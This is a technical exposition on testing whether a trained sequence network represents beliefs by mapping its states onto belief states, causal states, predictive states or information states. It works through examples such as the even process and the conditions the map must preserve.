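# Testing whether a network represents beliefs by mapping its states onto belief states or causal states

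## Hidden states, beliefs and what a network carries forward

A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible conditions of something an observer cannot see directly, given what the observer has seen and done so far. The idea comes from statistics and control theory, where it addresses how much of the past a system must keep to predict or act well. The same question arises for neural networks trained on sequences. Such a network receives one input at a time and stores what it keeps of the past as a list of numbers, and researchers want to know whether those numbers amount to beliefs. Under one proposed test, they do if there is a map from the network's internal states to belief states that still holds after each new input updates both.

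### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

The simplest setting has no actions. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a finite set of states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. Travers and Crutchfield (2010), in *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, specify such a model by its states, its alphabet of symbols and, for each symbol x, a table Tₓ. The entry Tₓ(i, j) is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

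The running example is the even process, which has two hidden states, A and B. From A it emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B it always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in pairs, so every run of 1s between two 0s has even length. Although the process has only two states, no fixed window of recent symbols is always enough to predict it. If a predictor keeps only the last ten symbols and all ten are 1s, it cannot determine whether the length of the run so far is even or odd, and therefore whether a 0 can come next.

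Suppose the observer knows the model, and write b(i) for the probability it gives to state i. When a symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule yields the new belief b′. For each state j, the observer adds up b(i)Tₓ(i, j) over all i, which gives the joint probability of seeing x and ending in j. It then divides by the total probability of x:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tₓ(i, j) / Pr(x | b), where Pr(x | b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ b(i) Tₓ(i, j)

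Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers (2013), in *Exact Complexity*, call these distributions mixed states and credit the statistician David Blackwell with their first use.

Before any symbol arrives, the observer can base its belief only on the long-run fraction of time the process spends in each state. Half the steps from A lead to B, and every step from B leads back to A, so the process spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. The starting belief is (2/3, 1/3), with A listed first.

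If the next symbol is a 1, either the process was in A and moved to B, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or it was in B and moved to A, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The two are equal, so the new belief is (1/2, 1/2). A second 1 gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for ending in B and 1/2 for ending in A. Dividing by their sum, 3/4, gives the belief (2/3, 1/3) again. A 0 at any point changes the belief to (1, 0), because only A emits 0 and the process then stays in A. From (1, 0), a 1 changes the belief to (0, 1), and the 1 that must follow changes it back. No other belief occurs, as Crutchfield and colleagues also find for this example.

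| Belief (A, B) | Shortest history that produces it | Probability that 0 comes next | Belief after 0 | Belief after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3) | nothing seen yet | 1/3 | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 1/4 | (1, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 01 | 0 | cannot happen | (1, 0) |

The two uncertain beliefs occur only before the first 0. Once a 0 has appeared, the observer knows the hidden state and continues to know it, because the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. The chance of seeing no 0 halves with every two symbols, so after ten symbols it is 1 in 32. Histories sampled from deep inside long sequences will therefore hardly ever include the two uncertain beliefs, which make up half of the table.

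The belief is enough for prediction because, given the hidden state, the future of the process does not depend on how it reached that state. The probability of any future sequence, of any length, is therefore the average of its probabilities from each hidden state, weighted by the belief. The updated belief b′ depends only on b and the new symbol, so an observer that keeps the belief can discard the rest of the history.

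In general, the network cannot keep much less than the belief. The single most probable state is too little. In the even process, the beliefs (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 0) both make A the best guess, but the probability that a 0 comes next is 1/3 under the first and 1/2 under the second. The next-symbol probabilities can also be too little. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen nothing and one who has just seen 01 both give the next symbol even odds, but only the second knows that the symbol after that will be 0. The even process is unusually convenient here because its four beliefs give four different probabilities for the next symbol.

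It is also convenient because it has only four belief states, which fit in a small table. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), the set of beliefs that a finite hidden Markov model can visit is generically infinite. One of the paper's examples has only two hidden states, but its beliefs form a Cantor set, which consists of infinitely many points on a line with a gap between any two. When the set of beliefs is infinite, any comparison with a trained network has to work from a sample of histories.

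### Acting on a belief

An agent also chooses actions, and its actions change what it will see. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with sets of world states, actions and observations, and three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to s′; R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward; and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′. The agent never observes s itself. It tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards discounted. Its history is the sequence of actions and observations so far.

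The belief update has the same form as before, with the action added:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate belief updating with a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other three squares look alike. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and it stays put if it runs into the end of the row. It begins with probability 1/3 on each of the three ordinary squares. Suppose it moves east and does not see the goal. The first square then has a weight of 0.067, since the robot could end up there by slipping west from either the first or the second square. The second and fourth squares have weights of 0.3 each. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities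 are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. Neither observation tells the robot which of the three ordinary squares it is on, but it has still learned a good deal about its position because it remembers its moves.

Control theorists had worked on this problem long before. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied how to control a Markov process whose state is only partly known to the controller. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* used the set of all probability distributions over states as the state space of the control problem. This turns a partially observed problem into a fully observed one, called the belief MDP, because the agent always knows its own belief. The states of the belief MDP are the beliefs, and its actions are the original actions. The expected reward for action a in belief b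 is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and the probability of moving from b to b′ under a is the sum of Pr(o | a, b) over all observations o that update b to b′.

The reward for a belief state is the average of the rewards for the underlying states, weighted by b(s). Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the agent can't raise this reward by choosing to believe it is in a good state, because the update determines its belief. If the model behind the update is correct, b(s) is the true probability of s given the history, so the average is the agent's true expected reward. The best policy for the belief MDP, run together with a correct update, is then optimal for the original problem, but this is not guaranteed if the model is wrong.

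*From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (Kori and Watanabe, 2026) gives a small example of how hidden states affect expected reward. A first action gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to one of two states that look the same. Action a then gives 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while action b gives 0 in the first and 2 in the second. An agent that could see the state would choose correctly each time and expect a total reward of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. An agent that cannot see it has the belief (1/2, 1/2), under which a has an expected reward of 0.5 and b has 1, so it picks b and expects a total of 2. The optimal value of the belief MDP is also 2, which matches what an agent can attain in the original problem.

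An agent can act well without updating a belief, though. Kaelbling and colleagues show that for a fixed number of remaining steps, the space of beliefs divides into regions, each with one plan that is best throughout it. An agent that has picked its plan can carry it out just by reacting to observations. Good behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence that anything inside the agent tracks a belief.

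### The network as a machine

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. It holds a vector of numbers h, combines it with the input x to produce a new vector, and computes its output from the vector it holds:

h′ = F(h, x), y = G(h)

Training sets the weights inside F and G. For the test, the trained network is a machine with a state, an update and an output, which computer scientists call a Moore machine. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) starts from the same description of a physical system, but also allows the update to be random. The belief machine in the table above is also a Moore machine. Its state is a belief, its update is Bayes' rule, and its output is the probability of the next symbol.

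A network's state is everything it carries forward that, together with the next input, determines its next state and output. The LSTM, a common recurrent design, carries two vectors from step to step, so a researcher who records only one of them misses part of the state. Two histories could then match in the recorded vector but diverge on the next input, with nothing in the recording to explain the difference. A claim about what the network represents applies only to its reachable states, which are those that some possible input history produces. A vector of 64 real numbers can take infinitely many values, but with two input symbols, at most 2ⁿ of them can arise n steps after the starting state.

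### Reading a belief out of the numbers

Researchers usually look for a belief in a network by fitting a decoder, or probe, which is a function that estimates a chosen quantity from the network's state. Shai and colleagues did this with transformers, networks that process a whole stretch of context together instead of updating one running vector. They trained the networks to predict symbols from hidden Markov models they had chosen, so they could compute the correct belief for every input sequence. They recorded the network's activations a on those sequences and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that made Wa + c as close as possible to the belief. For a process with three hidden states, whose beliefs form a fractal pattern in a triangle, the fitted map recovered the pattern from 64 activations. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences and fitted again,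 the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

A successful decoder shows that the belief can be recovered from the activations. Whether the network represents the belief is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because the activations need not look like probabilities. They may be negative or exceed 1, and they need not sum to 1. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking a moving object, also stores numbers that are not probabilities. It keeps an estimated position and a measure of its spread, which together determine a whole distribution. Biehl and Virgo likewise allow a machine's states to parameterise beliefs without being beliefs.

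We can rename the states of the four-state belief machine for the even process, using 5 for (2/3, 1/3), −2 for (1/2, 1/2), 0.1 for (1, 0) and 30 for (0, 1). The renamed machine starts at 5. Input 1 swaps 5 with −2 and 0.1 with 30. Input 0 leads to 0.1 from every state except 30, where a 0 cannot arrive. The machine outputs the probability that a 0 comes next, which is 1/3 at 5, 1/4 at −2, 1/2 at 0.1 and 0 at 30. It gives the same predictions as the original on every possible history, and for the same reason, since each of its steps is a Bayes update under another name.

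If the original machine holds beliefs, it is hard to see why the copy would not. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, call two machine graphs isomorphic when a one-to-one matching of their states preserves the arrows and their labels, and the copy matches the original in this way. A test that passes both machines is coordinate-free, meaning that it depends on how states follow one another and what they output, whatever numbers represent them. A linear decoder is not coordinate-free. No straight-line function of the state's number (5, −2, 0.1 or 30) returns the right probability of A for all four states, although a four-row table does. The transitions must still agree with Bayes' rule, even though the numbers are arbitrary. If input 1 led from 0.1 to 5, the same table would assign the belief (2/3, 1/3) after the history 01, where Bayes'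 rule gives (0, 1).

A trained network will seldom match the belief machine state for state. Many different network vectors may correspond to one belief, so the map must allow this. Such a map is a homomorphism if it preserves outputs and if updating and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then updating. The belief depends on the choice of model and hidden states, and two models with different hidden states can generate the same symbols. Causal states and predictive states avoid that choice. A causal state groups together histories that give the same probability distribution over futures, and a predictive state lists the probabilities of selected future events.

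## Choosing what the network should be mapped onto

A belief depends on a model, so a researcher who tests a network for beliefs has to choose a model first. The same network may pass with one model and fail with another. Causal states and predictive states depend only on the probabilities of observations. Information states also depend on reward, and can leave out much of the information that the other targets keep.

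### Beliefs and the choice of model

Three models of a fair coin show the problem. The obvious model has one hidden state, which emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the belief never changes. A second model has two hidden states, A and B. Each emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model switches states after every toss. If it starts in A, the belief alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third model has one state for each face of the coin and moves to the state for whichever face has just come up, so the belief depends on the last symbol. An observer could not tell from any sequence of tosses, however long, which of the three models produced it.

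A network that always outputs 1/2 and never changes its state predicts this coin perfectly. It passes the test with the one-state model because its single state maps to the single belief. It fails with the alternating model because one network state cannot map to two beliefs. This failure does not show a flaw in the network, since the alternating model contains a distinction that makes no difference to the symbols and is not needed to predict them perfectly.

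*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) gives a larger example, in which a robot handles what amounts to a deck of thirteen cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. A model with one hidden state for every order of the cards has 13! states, or about six billion, so a belief over them is a list of six billion probabilities. Many of the differences between these orders, such as which of two red cards comes first, never affect the colours the robot sees.

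Beliefs have the advantage of being about things we have names for. In the corridor that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, the belief gives the probability that the robot is on each square, and an engineer may want to know whether a network tracks these probabilities. In asking this, the engineer has already chosen a model. But if two squares always led to the same future observations, training a network to predict observations would not teach it to tell them apart.

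### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, define a causal state as a set of histories. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state when

Pr(w | h) = Pr(w | h′) for every sequence w of future symbols, of every length.

The definition mentions no hidden states. All histories of the fair coin belong to one causal state, whichever model produced the tosses.

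One way to find the causal states is to group histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then split any group whose histories give different probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. For the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, the first step groups the empty history with the history 01, and the second step separates them.

The robot's deck shows why futures of every length matter. The cards come round again in the same order after the first pass, so a robot that has seen red then black should expect different colours thirteen cards later from one that has seen black then red. The causal states must therefore keep the order of up to thirteen colours, which makes at most 16,383 states, compared with six billion orders of the cards. According to Rosas and colleagues, the robot needs only the numbers of red and black cards it has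 seen since the last shuffle, which gives roughly 13² states. These counts fix the odds for the next card on the first pass through the deck, but they omit the order needed to predict the colours on later passes.

For causal states to serve as a target, they also need an update rule. Suppose h and h′ belong to the same causal state and the symbol x arrives. For any continuation w,

Pr(w | hx) = Pr(xw | h) / Pr(x | h).

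Both probabilities on the right are the same for h′, so hx and h′x also share a causal state. The current causal state and the next symbol therefore determine the next causal state. The causal states, these transitions and their probabilities make up the epsilon-machine of the process.

Although the definition compares infinitely many futures, a finite check is often enough. Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, proves that for any two states of an epsilon-machine with r states, some sequence of at most r − 1 symbols has a different probability from each. In the proof, each sequence gives a list of r numbers, its probabilities from each of the r states. Allowing sequences to be one symbol longer either adds a dimension to the space that these lists span or shows that no longer sequence will add one, and the space can have at most r dimensions.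 The same argument applies to any two beliefs over r hidden states. With two hidden states, as in the even process, the probabilities for the next symbol determine the probabilities of all future sequences.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove three results that make causal states an attractive target. The first is that causal states are sufficient, meaning that knowing the causal state is as useful for predicting any future as knowing the whole history. This follows directly from the definition of causal states.

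Second, causal states are minimal. If another way of sorting histories into classes predicts as well as the causal states do, none of its classes can mix histories from two causal states. In the even process, for example, the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 after the history 0 and with probability 0 after the history 01. A class containing both histories would give them the same forecast, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Each class must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from histories of probability zero, so a function maps the classes to the causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the size of a summary by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to record which class the history is in. Applying a function cannot raise entropy, so no equally good summary has lower entropy than the causal states. In the even process, this entropy is about 0.92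 bits once a 0 has appeared, because the process spends two thirds of its time in one state and one third in the other.

Third, causal states are unique. Any summary that predicts as well as they do and has the same entropy groups the histories the same way, again apart from histories of probability zero.

The function in the minimality proof is also the map that the test is meant to find. A network with a fixed starting state sorts histories into classes by the network state each one produces. If its output is the correct next-symbol probability after every history, its current state also fixes the probability of any longer future, because a researcher could feed in that future's symbols one at a time and multiply the outputs. The network's classes therefore predict as well as the causal states do, so a function from its reachable states to causal states must exist. In this sense, a perfect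 predictor has to track causal states, though it does not have to track the alternating states of the coin.

Causal states are the minimal summary of the past only if the summary must predict futures of every length. If two histories lead to different predictions only for the hundredth symbol from now, a summary that only has to predict the next ten symbols can merge them. Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume infinitely long pasts and exclude the transient causal states that an observer passes through while it has little evidence, which leaves two causal states for the even process. A network starts with no history, so its target should include the transient states, for a total of four.

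These four causal states correspond one to one with the four beliefs computed earlier for the even process, because the two hidden states of that model are the two recurrent causal states. Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, shows that updating beliefs over the states of a finite epsilon-machine produces an epsilon-machine again, but that starting from an arbitrary hidden Markov model may not. A researcher who wants to work with beliefs can therefore use the epsilon-machine as the model. They can also keep any correct model and merge beliefs that give the same predictions, which Rosas and colleagues prove leads to the same result. For the alternating coin, this merges the two beliefs into one.

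### Causal states with actions

An agent's future observations depend on its future actions. Barnett and Crutchfield extended causal states to this case in 2015. Two histories of actions and observations belong to the same causal state if, for every possible sequence of future actions, the observations that follow have the same probabilities after either history. The resulting machine, called the epsilon-transducer, takes actions as inputs and produces observations as outputs.

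Covering every possible sequence can make the target very large. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with one hidden bit. Action 0 replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is sometimes wrong. If one reading in five is wrong, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by four, and each reading of 0 divides them by four. The agent's belief then depends on how many more 1s than 0s it has read since the last toss. If the agent keeps choosing action 1, this difference can grow without limit, and each value gives a different probability for the next reading, so the environment has infinitely many causal states.

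Baltieri and colleagues then connect the environment to a simple controller that resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and resets it again. At most three readings now follow each reset, so the difference stays between −3 and 3 and at most seven beliefs occur. A network trained to predict this controller's records needs only finitely many states. Just before a reset, it could discard all its information about the bit, which is about to be replaced. Such a network would fail a test against the epsilon-transducer of the environment, even though it predicts everything in its training data.

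The researcher therefore has to decide which actions the target should cover. An agent that plans by comparing actions needs to know what would follow from actions it may never take, and the unrestricted epsilon-transducer is a suitable target for testing whether a network represents this. For claims about predicting the interaction as it actually unfolds, Baltieri and colleagues define a separate machine that outputs actions and observations together. Its states also have to keep track of the controller, because the environment's causal states don't help predict whether the controller will hold the bit once or twice.

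### Predictive states

Causal states are only labels, so they don't show when two histories have similar futures. Predictive states instead describe each history with numbers, which are the probabilities of "tests". Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced predictive states in 2001, and Singh, James and Rudary developed the theory in 2004. In this literature, a test is a possible piece of the future, consisting of actions the agent might take and observations that might follow. Its probability after a given history is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. For a pure predictor, a test is just a string of future symbols.

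Histories and tests can be arranged in a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. Two histories belong to the same causal state exactly when their rows are equal. A predictive state consists of a few entries from a row, from which the rest can be calculated. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns from which every other column can be obtained as a fixed weighted sum. The tests for these columns are called core tests.

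This is part of the table for the even process. The empty test, which asks for nothing, always has probability 1.

| History | Empty test | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing seen yet | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Let p be the probability that the next symbol is 1, which is the entry in the column headed 1. The other columns are then 1 − p, 1/2, p − 1/2 and p/2. Each is a fixed multiple of the first column plus a fixed multiple of the second, and the same holds for every longer test, so the rank is 2. Since the first column is always 1, a predictor only has to store p.

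The update also follows from the table. After a 1, the new probability of a 1 is the old probability of 11 divided by the old probability of 1, or 1/(2p). After a 0, the process is certainly in state A, so p becomes 1/2. Before any symbols arrive, p is 2/3. A 1 changes it to 3/4, and another 1 changes it back to 2/3. Once a 0 has set p to 1/2, a run of 1s makes it alternate between 1 and 1/2. The value of p therefore shows whether the length of the current run of 1s is even or odd.

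The nonlinear rule 1/(2p) comes from a linear one. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, uses a version of the table, called a Hankel matrix, in which each entry is the probability of the history and the test together. For the even process, let x be the probability of the history so far and y the probability of that history followed by a 1, so that p = y/x. A 1 changes (x, y) to (y, x/2), and a 0 changes it to (x − y, (x − y)/2). Both rules are linear. A machine with a vector for its state, a linear rule for each input and a linear output is called a linear machine.

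The rank of the Hankel matrix is the smallest number of dimensions that a linear machine for the process can have. Cifuentes notes that all linear machines of that size are the same up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. In the even process, for example, the belief over A and B is (2 − 2p, 2p − 1), so the belief determines p. Changing coordinates in this way preserves the straight-line relations between states, which makes predictive states a natural target for a linear decoder. But the result covers only linear machines. A trained network need not be one, so its activations need not be a linear function of p even if it tracks p perfectly.

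A predictive state can also be far more compact than a list of causal states. Any machine with n hidden states gives a linear machine with at most n dimensions, because the vector can hold one weight for each hidden state. In the environment with one hidden bit, the infinitely many causal states are therefore points on a line, each located by the probability that the bit is 1.

Some processes have a finite linear machine but no finite hidden Markov model. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and LSTMs on ordinary computers to predict such processes. One of them, the Bloch walk, can be generated with a single quantum bit of memory. For each history, the researchers computed the vector of the smallest linear machine and fitted an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, from the network's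 activations to that vector. The fitted points reproduced the geometry of the correct vectors, while untrained networks gave high errors. For the Bloch walk, no belief over finitely many hidden states could have served as an exact target.

Cifuentes writes that no earlier experiment had found linear machines in the hidden layers of modern models. This seems to conflict with the results of Riechers and colleagues, unless Cifuentes means only machines that take actions as inputs or requires more evidence than a good fit.

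Linear machines are harder to interpret, though, because their vectors can have negative entries, which cannot be probabilities. Rosas and colleagues point out that in that case one cannot simulate the machine by drawing one hidden state after another, as one can with a hidden Markov model.

### Why general machines have no unique smallest form

One might try to settle the choice of hidden-state model by always using the smallest one. In general, however, there is no single smallest model. Consider a sequence in which each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 2/3, and suppose it begins just after a 0. Two machines generate it:

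- The first stores the last symbol. In state 0 it emits 0 with probability 2/3, in state 1 it emits 1 with probability 2/3, and it then moves to the state named after the symbol it emitted.
- The second stores the next symbol. In state 0 it always emits 0 and in state 1 it always emits 1. It then stays in the same state with probability 2/3 and switches otherwise. Its first state is 0 with probability 2/3.

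Both machines have two states, which is the minimum, because successive symbols from a one-state machine would be independent. Yet neither machine maps onto the other, because a map that preserves outputs can only match states that emit 1 with the same probability. Those probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3 in the first machine, and 0 and 1 in the second.

The first machine is predictive because its state gives no information about the future beyond what the history gives. The second machine's state determines the next symbol, which the history does not, so that machine is not predictive. No history makes a 1 certain to come next, so state 1 of the second machine has no causal state to map to. In a predictive machine, the future has the same probabilities given a state as given any history that leads to it, so the state can map to the causal state of those histories. Every predictive machine for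 a process therefore has a map onto the epsilon-machine, or onto the epsilon-transducer if there are actions. Rosas and colleagues prove this, and Cifuentes restates it.

Linear machines have a unique smallest form for a different reason. The row of the Hankel matrix for a history is a linear function of the vector that the machine holds after that history. Every linear machine for the process therefore has a linear map onto the space of rows. If the machine has no spare dimensions, this map is invertible, so any two machines of the smallest size are related by a change of coordinates. The two machines above are related in this way once beliefs replace their states. After a 1, the belief over the last symbol is (0, 1) and the belief over the next symbol is (1/3, 2/3). After a 0, the belief over the last symbol is (1, 0) and the belief over the next symbol is (2/3, 1/3). The same invertible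 matrix converts the first belief into the second in both cases.

Hidden-state machines are harder to shrink. The usual method merges states that behave identically, but Rosas and colleagues explain that this cannot remove a state whose future is a mixture of other states' futures, even though a linear machine could do without it. The result also depends on the starting machine. Rosas and colleagues know of no general procedure for finding the machine with the fewest states, and Cifuentes shows that allowing for small errors does not restore uniqueness.

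The tradeoff for a unique answer is that the epsilon-machine may not be the smallest machine of all. Wieczyński notes that it is minimal only among predictive machines in which the current state and the next symbol fix the next state. For example, the environment with one hidden bit has two hidden states but infinitely many causal states. This restriction matters little when choosing a target for a network, because a network with a fixed starting state also computes its state from the history and cannot contain more information about the future than the history does.

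### Targets that depend on reward

Apart from beliefs, all the targets so far are designed for prediction. An agent may need less information than prediction requires, or different information. Suppose an agent sees a lamp once, at the start, which is red or green with equal probability. It then presses a red or a green lever at every step. The lever that matches the lamp gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent never sees the reward. Meanwhile, a fan hums or is silent according to the even process, with 1 for a hum and 0 for silence. The agent's actions do not affect the fan.

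If the outputs are observations alone, the causal states carry information about the fan but not the lamp, because the lamp doesn't affect anything the agent will observe later. An agent that kept only these states would press the correct lever half the time. Counting reward among the outputs, as Rosas and colleagues allow, fixes this because the lamp changes the probability of reward.

| Target | What it tracks after the lamp | States | Best average reward per step |
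|---|---|---|---|
| Causal states of the observations | fan | 4 | 1/2 |
| Causal states of the observations and reward | fan and lamp | 8 | 1 |
| Smallest information state | lamp | 2 | 1 |

The smallest information state leaves out the fan. Under Subramanian and colleagues' 2022 definition, a summary of the history is an information state if it determines, for each action, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. An agent can then plan backwards using only the summary. At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. At each earlier step, it is the one with the highest total of expected reward and the expected value of the next summary.

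The second condition is necessary because the agent can react to what it learns. Suppose the lamp is broken and the agent doesn't know which lever gives a reward. In one case a sign is about to reveal the answer, and in the other there is no sign. Any fixed sequence of presses has the same expected reward in both cases, but an agent that can wait and read the sign will do better. The second condition separates the two cases because the summary will change to "red" or "green" with equal probability if there is a sign, and will stay at "unknown" if there isn't.

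Many summaries meet both conditions, including the complete history, the belief under a correct model, and the causal states of observations and reward. A claim that a network represents an information state means little until the researcher specifies which one. The smallest information state also depends on the reward. If the levers gave a reward only when the fan was humming, the agent's expected reward would depend on the fan, and the lamp alone would no longer be an information state. But the causal states of the observations are enough for any reward that depends only on future actions and observations.

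A perfect predictor must have a map onto the causal states, which makes them a good target for predictors. Information states also lack this guarantee, since an optimal agent need not have a map even onto the smallest information state. Suppose the lamp could also be blue, in which case the red lever gives a reward of 2 and the green lever still gives nothing. Red and blue are different information states because the expected rewards differ, but the agent can press the red lever after both without distinguishing them. A network trained only to choose actions could therefore fail the test and still act perfectly. If it also had to estimate its future reward correctly, it would need to distinguish red from blue.

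## What the map has to preserve

After choosing a target, the researcher must specify exactly what condition the map has to meet. For beliefs, the condition has three parts, covering the network's starting state, updates and outputs. A map that meets the first two parts gives the correct belief after every history. For an agent, the researcher must also decide which histories to include, because the agent's choices determine which ones occur.

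### The three parts of the condition

Let m be a network state, m₀ the state the network starts in, F its update and G its output. Let b₀ be the belief before any input, and let B(b, x) be the belief that Bayes' rule gives when input x arrives at belief b. A map φ from reachable network states to beliefs has to meet three conditions:

- The starting state maps to the prior: φ(m₀) = b₀.
- Updating and then mapping gives the same belief as mapping and then updating: φ(F(m, x)) = B(φ(m), x), for every reachable state m and every input x that is possible under the belief φ(m).
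- The output depends on the network state only through the belief: G(m) = g(φ(m)) for some function g.

For a predictor, g(b) is the probability of each next symbol under the belief b. For an agent, g is a policy, which assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every belief.

A network can fail the starting condition even if all its updates are right. Consider a network for the even process with only two states, which map to the beliefs (1, 0) and (0, 1). A 1 swaps the two states, and a 0 in the first state leaves the network where it is. These updates all agree with Bayes' rule. But if the network starts in the first state, its initial belief is that the process is certainly in A, when the correct belief is (2/3, 1/3). After a single 1, its belief makes a 0 impossible, when the correct probability of a 0 is 1/4. If a 0 then arrives, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero,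 so the update condition allows any next state. If the network goes to the first state, its beliefs are correct from then on.

The output condition rules out a network that tracks the belief perfectly but acts on something else. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a similar problem in language-model agents that read a transcript of everything they have done and seen. Two transcripts can lead to the same belief but differ in wording or order, and the model may respond to them differently. The paper proposes a separate program that computes the belief and gives the language model only that belief, with a fresh call at every step. The probability of each action then depends only on the belief, although the resulting policy may still be poor.

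The first two conditions guarantee a correct belief after every history, by induction on the length of the history. Let mₜ be the network state after t inputs and bₜ the correct belief. The starting condition gives φ(m₀) = b₀. Now suppose that φ(mₜ) = bₜ and that a possible input x arrives. Then

φ(mₜ₊₁) = φ(F(mₜ, x)) = B(φ(mₜ), x) = B(bₜ, x) = bₜ₊₁.

The second equality is the update condition, and the third uses the assumption that the belief was correct one step earlier. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proves a more general version that also covers continuous states and inputs. The proof takes whatever belief the map assigns to the initial state as the prior, so it needs no starting condition, and shows that the later beliefs follow from that prior and the model.

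The induction also lets us prove that no map exists by finding two histories that leave the network in the same state but have different correct beliefs. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove the converse, that some function maps the states to the beliefs if histories that share an internal state always share a belief.

### From network states to the belief MDP

An agent's belief update needs the action as well as the observation. Suppose the network receives both, so that its next state is F(m, a, o), and suppose the update condition holds for every action:

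φ(F(m, a, o)) = B(φ(m), a, o).

The network states then form their own decision process. In state m, action a has expected reward r(φ(m), a), the same as in the belief MDP at φ(m). The network then receives observation o with probability Pr(o | a, φ(m)) and moves to F(m, a, o). These expected rewards and probabilities are the true ones because φ(m) is the correct belief.

The map φ is a homomorphism from this process to the belief MDP. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a homomorphism of decision processes as a pair of maps, one between states and one between the actions available at each state, that preserve rewards and transition probabilities. Here the actions stay the same, so only the states need a map. The rewards agree because they are calculated from φ(m) in both processes.

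For any belief b′, the network moves to a state that maps to b′ when it receives an observation o for which φ(F(m, a, o)) = b′. By the update condition, these are the same observations for which B(φ(m), a, o) = b′. The belief MDP's probability of moving to b′ is the sum of these observations' probabilities, so it equals the network's probability of moving to a state that maps to b′, even if there are many such states.

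Without the requirement to preserve rewards, a map can preserve the transitions between beliefs and lose everything else. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) discusses an equivalence between belief MDPs that compares only how beliefs evolve under each action, with no condition on observations. Under that definition, a process with a single state is a valid target for any belief MDP. Every action leads from that state back to itself with probability 1, so sending all beliefs there preserves the transitions.

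*Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) notes that composing two homomorphisms gives another homomorphism. So if a network maps onto the belief MDP, it also maps onto any smaller process that the belief MDP maps onto, such as one whose states are the smallest information states.

The optimal value function carries over too. Write V\*(b) for the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can get from belief b onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

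V\*(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V\*(B(b, a, o)) ],

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Now give each network state m the value V\*(φ(m)). If we put φ(m) in place of b, the update condition lets us replace B(φ(m), a, o) with φ(F(m, a, o)). The result is the Bellman equation for the network's own decision process. When rewards are bounded, this equation has only one bounded solution, so V\*(φ(m)) is the optimal value of m. Any action that is best at the belief φ(m) is also best at m.

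### Consistent interpretations

Virgo and colleagues approach the same condition from the opposite direction, starting with a machine and looking for beliefs to assign to its states without contradiction. Biehl and Virgo extend this approach to machines that act. Their "consistent interpretation" consists of a set of hidden states, a model of how those states change and produce observations, and an interpretation map, which plays the same role as φ.

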